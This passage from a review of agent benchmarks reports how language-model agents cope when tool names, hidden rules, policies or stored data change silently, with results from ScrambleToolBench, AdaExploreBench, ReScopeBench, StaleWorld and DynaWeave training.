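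Toh and colleagues measure this persistence by counting calls to names that remapping has made outdated. They report averages of 3.67 calls per task for Qwen 3.6 27B, 2.33 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These averages evidently exclude many tasks, because Claude made only 70 outdated calls in the 80 tasks that followed a remapping.

A low count of outdated calls does not always mean that an agent adapts well. Gemini 2.5 Flash made none under remapping, but it also completed no episodes. If the count includes every call to a changed name, an agent that used cycle tracing would register up to seven.

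The timeouts test for the opposite mistake, abandoning a correct belief because of a temporary fault. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the failed call immediately in 71.8% of cases, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. With the other difficulties added, the share of failed calls that agents eventually repeated fell for eight of the 15 models and rose for seven, including the three strongest. Toh and colleagues nevertheless say that adding them made most models less persistent. Timeouts come with their own message, so agents can tell them apart from remapping more easily than if both produced the same symptom.

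Toh and colleagues also gave four models a persistent memory for recording what each tool does and how to solve each kind of task. The memory raised the average completion rate by 14 percentage points with remapping and by 8 points when the rules stayed fixed, so part of the gain came from better record-keeping rather than from revising beliefs. In the combined condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 20% to 50%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more outdated calls with memory than without it, perhaps because it did not remove old entries.

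More reasoning also helped with remapping. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. At low effort, it gave up early in every episode it failed. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 60% to 100%, mainly because it wasted fewer calls on names it had already explored. It was no more likely to take the shortcut of following the chain.

### Learning unknown rules that stay the same

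Agents can also do badly on unfamiliar rules that never change. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for testing this, called WorldTest, and applies it to 43 small grid worlds. The coloured cells in each world follow hidden rules, which may imitate growing plants or a strategy game. The agent explores each world with no set goal for as long as it chooses, and can reset the world at any time. It then has to show what it has learned.

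In the prediction task, the agent chooses the missing part of a picture from six options. In the planning task, it brings part of the grid into a given arrangement. Both tasks use the rules the agent has already learned. In the change detection task, one rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when.

People scored 90.2% overall, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% and OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%. The comparison favors people because their score uses the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile to represent someone who was paying attention. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

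Claude scored 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on prediction, but only 19.8% on change detection, although it knew in advance that a rule would change. The scoring explains some of this gap, because a random guess on prediction is right one time in six, while reporting a change too early earns nothing.

In the original comparison, people reset and waited more often than the five older models did. Resetting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, while the two together made up less than 7% in every model. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as someone would when testing a hypothesis. Some models identified evidence against a rule they had learned but still used the rule in their answers.

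Newer agents can learn at least some hidden rules quickly. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the agent has to probe an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex both reached the maximum score of 100 by the second episode on average. Over the first five episodes, Opus averaged 92.9 and Sol averaged 81.6. This is only one game, but the results suggest that early models' low scores on hidden, fixed rules may not be a good guide to how current models perform.

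### Rule changes that only appear as worse results

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a rule without announcing it or producing an error message. Its 256 test episodes involve decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each case, the agent sees several values and chooses one of four actions, from the weakest intervention to the strongest.

In a hypothetical manufacturing task, the agent sees a machine's temperature, speed and vibration, and chooses between leaving it alone, slowing it, calling a technician and shutting it down. At first, high temperature and low speed call for a stronger response, while vibration is irrelevant. After the rules change, vibration matters instead of temperature, and high speed calls for a stronger response instead of low speed. Every rule change in the benchmark likewise replaces one relevant factor and reverses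 the effect of another.

The agent can make up its own cases and see how well each action would work. It then decides batches of real cases and gets its scores. The harness removes the finished cases from the agent's context but keeps the scores and the results of the agent's experiments. The agent can therefore notice the change only by seeing its scores fall or by repeating an earlier experiment and getting a different result.

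The table gives the results of the five best models. Random choices would score 0%, and an agent that always chose the best action would score 100%. The last column shows how well the agent could describe what had changed.

| Model | Score | Different experiments per episode | Changes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
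| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |

After the rule changed, scores fell immediately by an average of 26.9 points across the six models that had clearly learned something. By the end of the episode, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, agents gave the same description of the rule before and after the change. They were worse at recognising that a factor's effect had reversed than at recognising that one factor had replaced another.

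Removing the rule change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points, while leaving the finished cases in the agent's context, which gave it the right evidence automatically, raised them by 9.4 points. So agents often failed because they had not collected that evidence themselves. Forcing them to run more experiments didn't help, probably because they chose uninformative ones.

More evidence can also mislead an agent once the rule has changed. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could still see the finished cases, and it also cut back the most on its own experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on old cases that no longer reflected the rule.

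GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing when the rules stayed the same, which is surprising given the lasting fall in scores after a rule change. Wang and colleagues think it was already close to its limit. It may instead have explored less when its scores gave it no reason to.

*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments to test rules it is unsure about, then uses the ones they confirm. It plays a simple game with a locked door and three keys, and the key that opens the door changes after 20 of 40 rounds. The agent solved 69.6% of the rounds, compared with 1.3% for a version that never updated its model of the game. That version would probably have failed many rounds even without the change of key, because some variants of the game contain conditions missing from its model.

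### Changes that make saved notes outdated

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep their saved notes up to date. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and course registration, with 16 to 32 tasks in each. Every task begins a new conversation, but the agent can save notes and look up its earlier work.

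There are 26 silent changes across the applications. A change may move a folder, alter a policy, withdraw a permission or require a different sequence of tools. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the deliveries folder moves but the deliveries policy stays the same, so the agent should update what it knows about the folder and keep what it knows about the policy. Limits on how much the agent can look up discourage it from relearning everything in each task.

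The table gives the results of the three models with the highest overall scores. The task scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Tasks without notes | Tasks with notes | First task after a change, with notes | Required updates in the notes after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |

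Notes helped a lot, but scores fell sharply when a change first affected a task. None of the 20 models tested had recorded more than 37.6% of the required updates by the end of that task. Some of the missing updates may have involved changes that the task did not reveal.

Huang and colleagues therefore followed 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. The share of new information in the notes rose from 21.5% after the first affected task to 64.6% after the fourth. Agents kept 88–91% of the information that was still valid, but they often left outdated entries uncorrected.

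Changes to the tools may be especially hard to recover from. When a folder or similar resource moved, notes were almost as useful as before by the fourth affected task. When the change affected which tools or sequences of tools worked, the benefit of notes at that point was still 8.7 points smaller than before the change. But the two kinds of change occurred in different applications, which may explain the difference.

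Li and colleagues find a similar problem in ProEvolve's online shop, where updates first add functions, then add shortcuts between existing ones, and finally remove some tools. GPT-5's success rate was 56% in the original shop and 77% after the shortcuts were added, but only 45% after the tools were removed. Its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 in the original shop to 20.6 after the removals, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked.

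The paper attributes the differences between versions to the updates, but each version has its own set of tasks, so some of the differences may come from task difficulty. All five models date from 2025.

The form in which agents received information from an earlier version mattered for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which did better with a full record of earlier interactions and worse with a summary. Li and colleagues suggest that the summary made the model too confident that old tools were still available. If so, a short note such as "use this tool to find orders" may be riskier than a record of when and how the tool worked.

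Outdated notes can also cause harm when only the data change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays a friend by phone number. If the number later passes to someone else, an agent that reuses the saved recipient pays a stranger.

The StaleWorld test runs each task in two versions, one with a silent change halfway through a series of runs and one without. An agent that retrieved earlier answers from memory got 83.4% of tasks right before the change and 18.4% after it. Comparison with the unchanged version shows that the change caused nearly all of the fall. The agent also directed payments, messages or other actions at the wrong target in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.1% for an agent without memory.

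To fix this, Ren and Zhang save, with each answer, the facts it depends on and a way to check them. Before reusing the saved recipient, the agent looks up who has the phone number now. With these checks, it solved 70.6% of tasks after the change, slightly more than an agent that started every task from scratch (68.9%), and each success cost about a quarter less. Both models in the study are fairly small. The main version of the method needs people to write checks for each type of task, but a version in which the model writes its own did nearly as well (69.3%).

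### How the changes compare with real ones

| Test | What changes | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ScrambleToolBench | Which tool a meaningless name refers to | Between tasks in one session |
| AdaExploreBench | Which facts matter for a decision, and how | During an episode |
| ReScopeBench | Policies, locations, permissions and working sequences of tools | Between tasks |
| ProEvolve | The set of tools and the data they can reach | Between versions |
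| StaleWorld | Data behind familiar applications | Between runs |

ReScopeBench and ProEvolve most resemble ordinary software updates, because most of what the agent knows remains true and the tools do recognisable jobs. StaleWorld's changes are also realistic, but they affect facts rather than rules. AdaExploreBench changes its rules at the most difficult time, while the agent is relying on them, but its agents make isolated decisions instead of working on a long task. None of these tests changes a familiar command halfway through a long task, as in the example of the web server that stops rereading its settings file.

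Across these tests, agents often keep relying on outdated knowledge and recover only partly or with considerable effort. The strongest agents do much better on some tests than on others. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every ScrambleToolBench episode with remapping, while the best model in AdaExploreBench never got back to its earlier level. One likely reason is that a remapped tool usually gives visibly different output, so the agent can find the new mapping by trying names. When a decision rule changes, the agent sees only that its scores get worse, and it has to design an experiment to find out why.

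### Training agents on changing tasks

Practice with changing tasks may help. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds outside events to existing tasks. For example, another guest may book a room just after the agent has found it free, or the user may move a meeting. Some events come with a message, and the agent has to discover the others itself. The system adjusts the grading to match the events but keeps the tools and the rules of the environment fixed.

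Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 successful runs on such tasks, then tested the models on three other benchmarks. CostBench changes prices, preferences and available tools during travel planning. ToolMaze injects the tool failures that Zhu and colleagues describe in *When Tools Fail*. The table shows the share of tasks that the models completed.

| Model size | CostBench, before and after training | ToolMaze with failures, before and after training |
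|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.0% → 70.3% | 12.1% → 22.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 72.4% → 90.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| 9 billion parameters | 86.8% → 92.4% | 26.4% → 28.3% |

The smallest model probably learned a lot about using tools in general. Its share of invalid calls on CostBench fell from 19.8% to 0.2%, and it also improved on ToolMaze tasks without any failures, from 42.5% to 53.3%. Yang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same tasks without the added events, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from those events.

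The kind of change in the training data mattered. With the same number of training runs, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 87.1% of CostBench tasks when its data included all three kinds (new requirements, changes in the environment and outside news). Without new requirements in the data, the model completed only 50.4%, less than before training.

The trained models still struggled when a tool returned wrong data without an error message. The largest one completed 10.3% of the ToolMaze tasks in which this fault was permanent, up from 10.0% before training. On the third benchmark, Gaia2, its score for adapting to events rose from 0% to only 2.1%.
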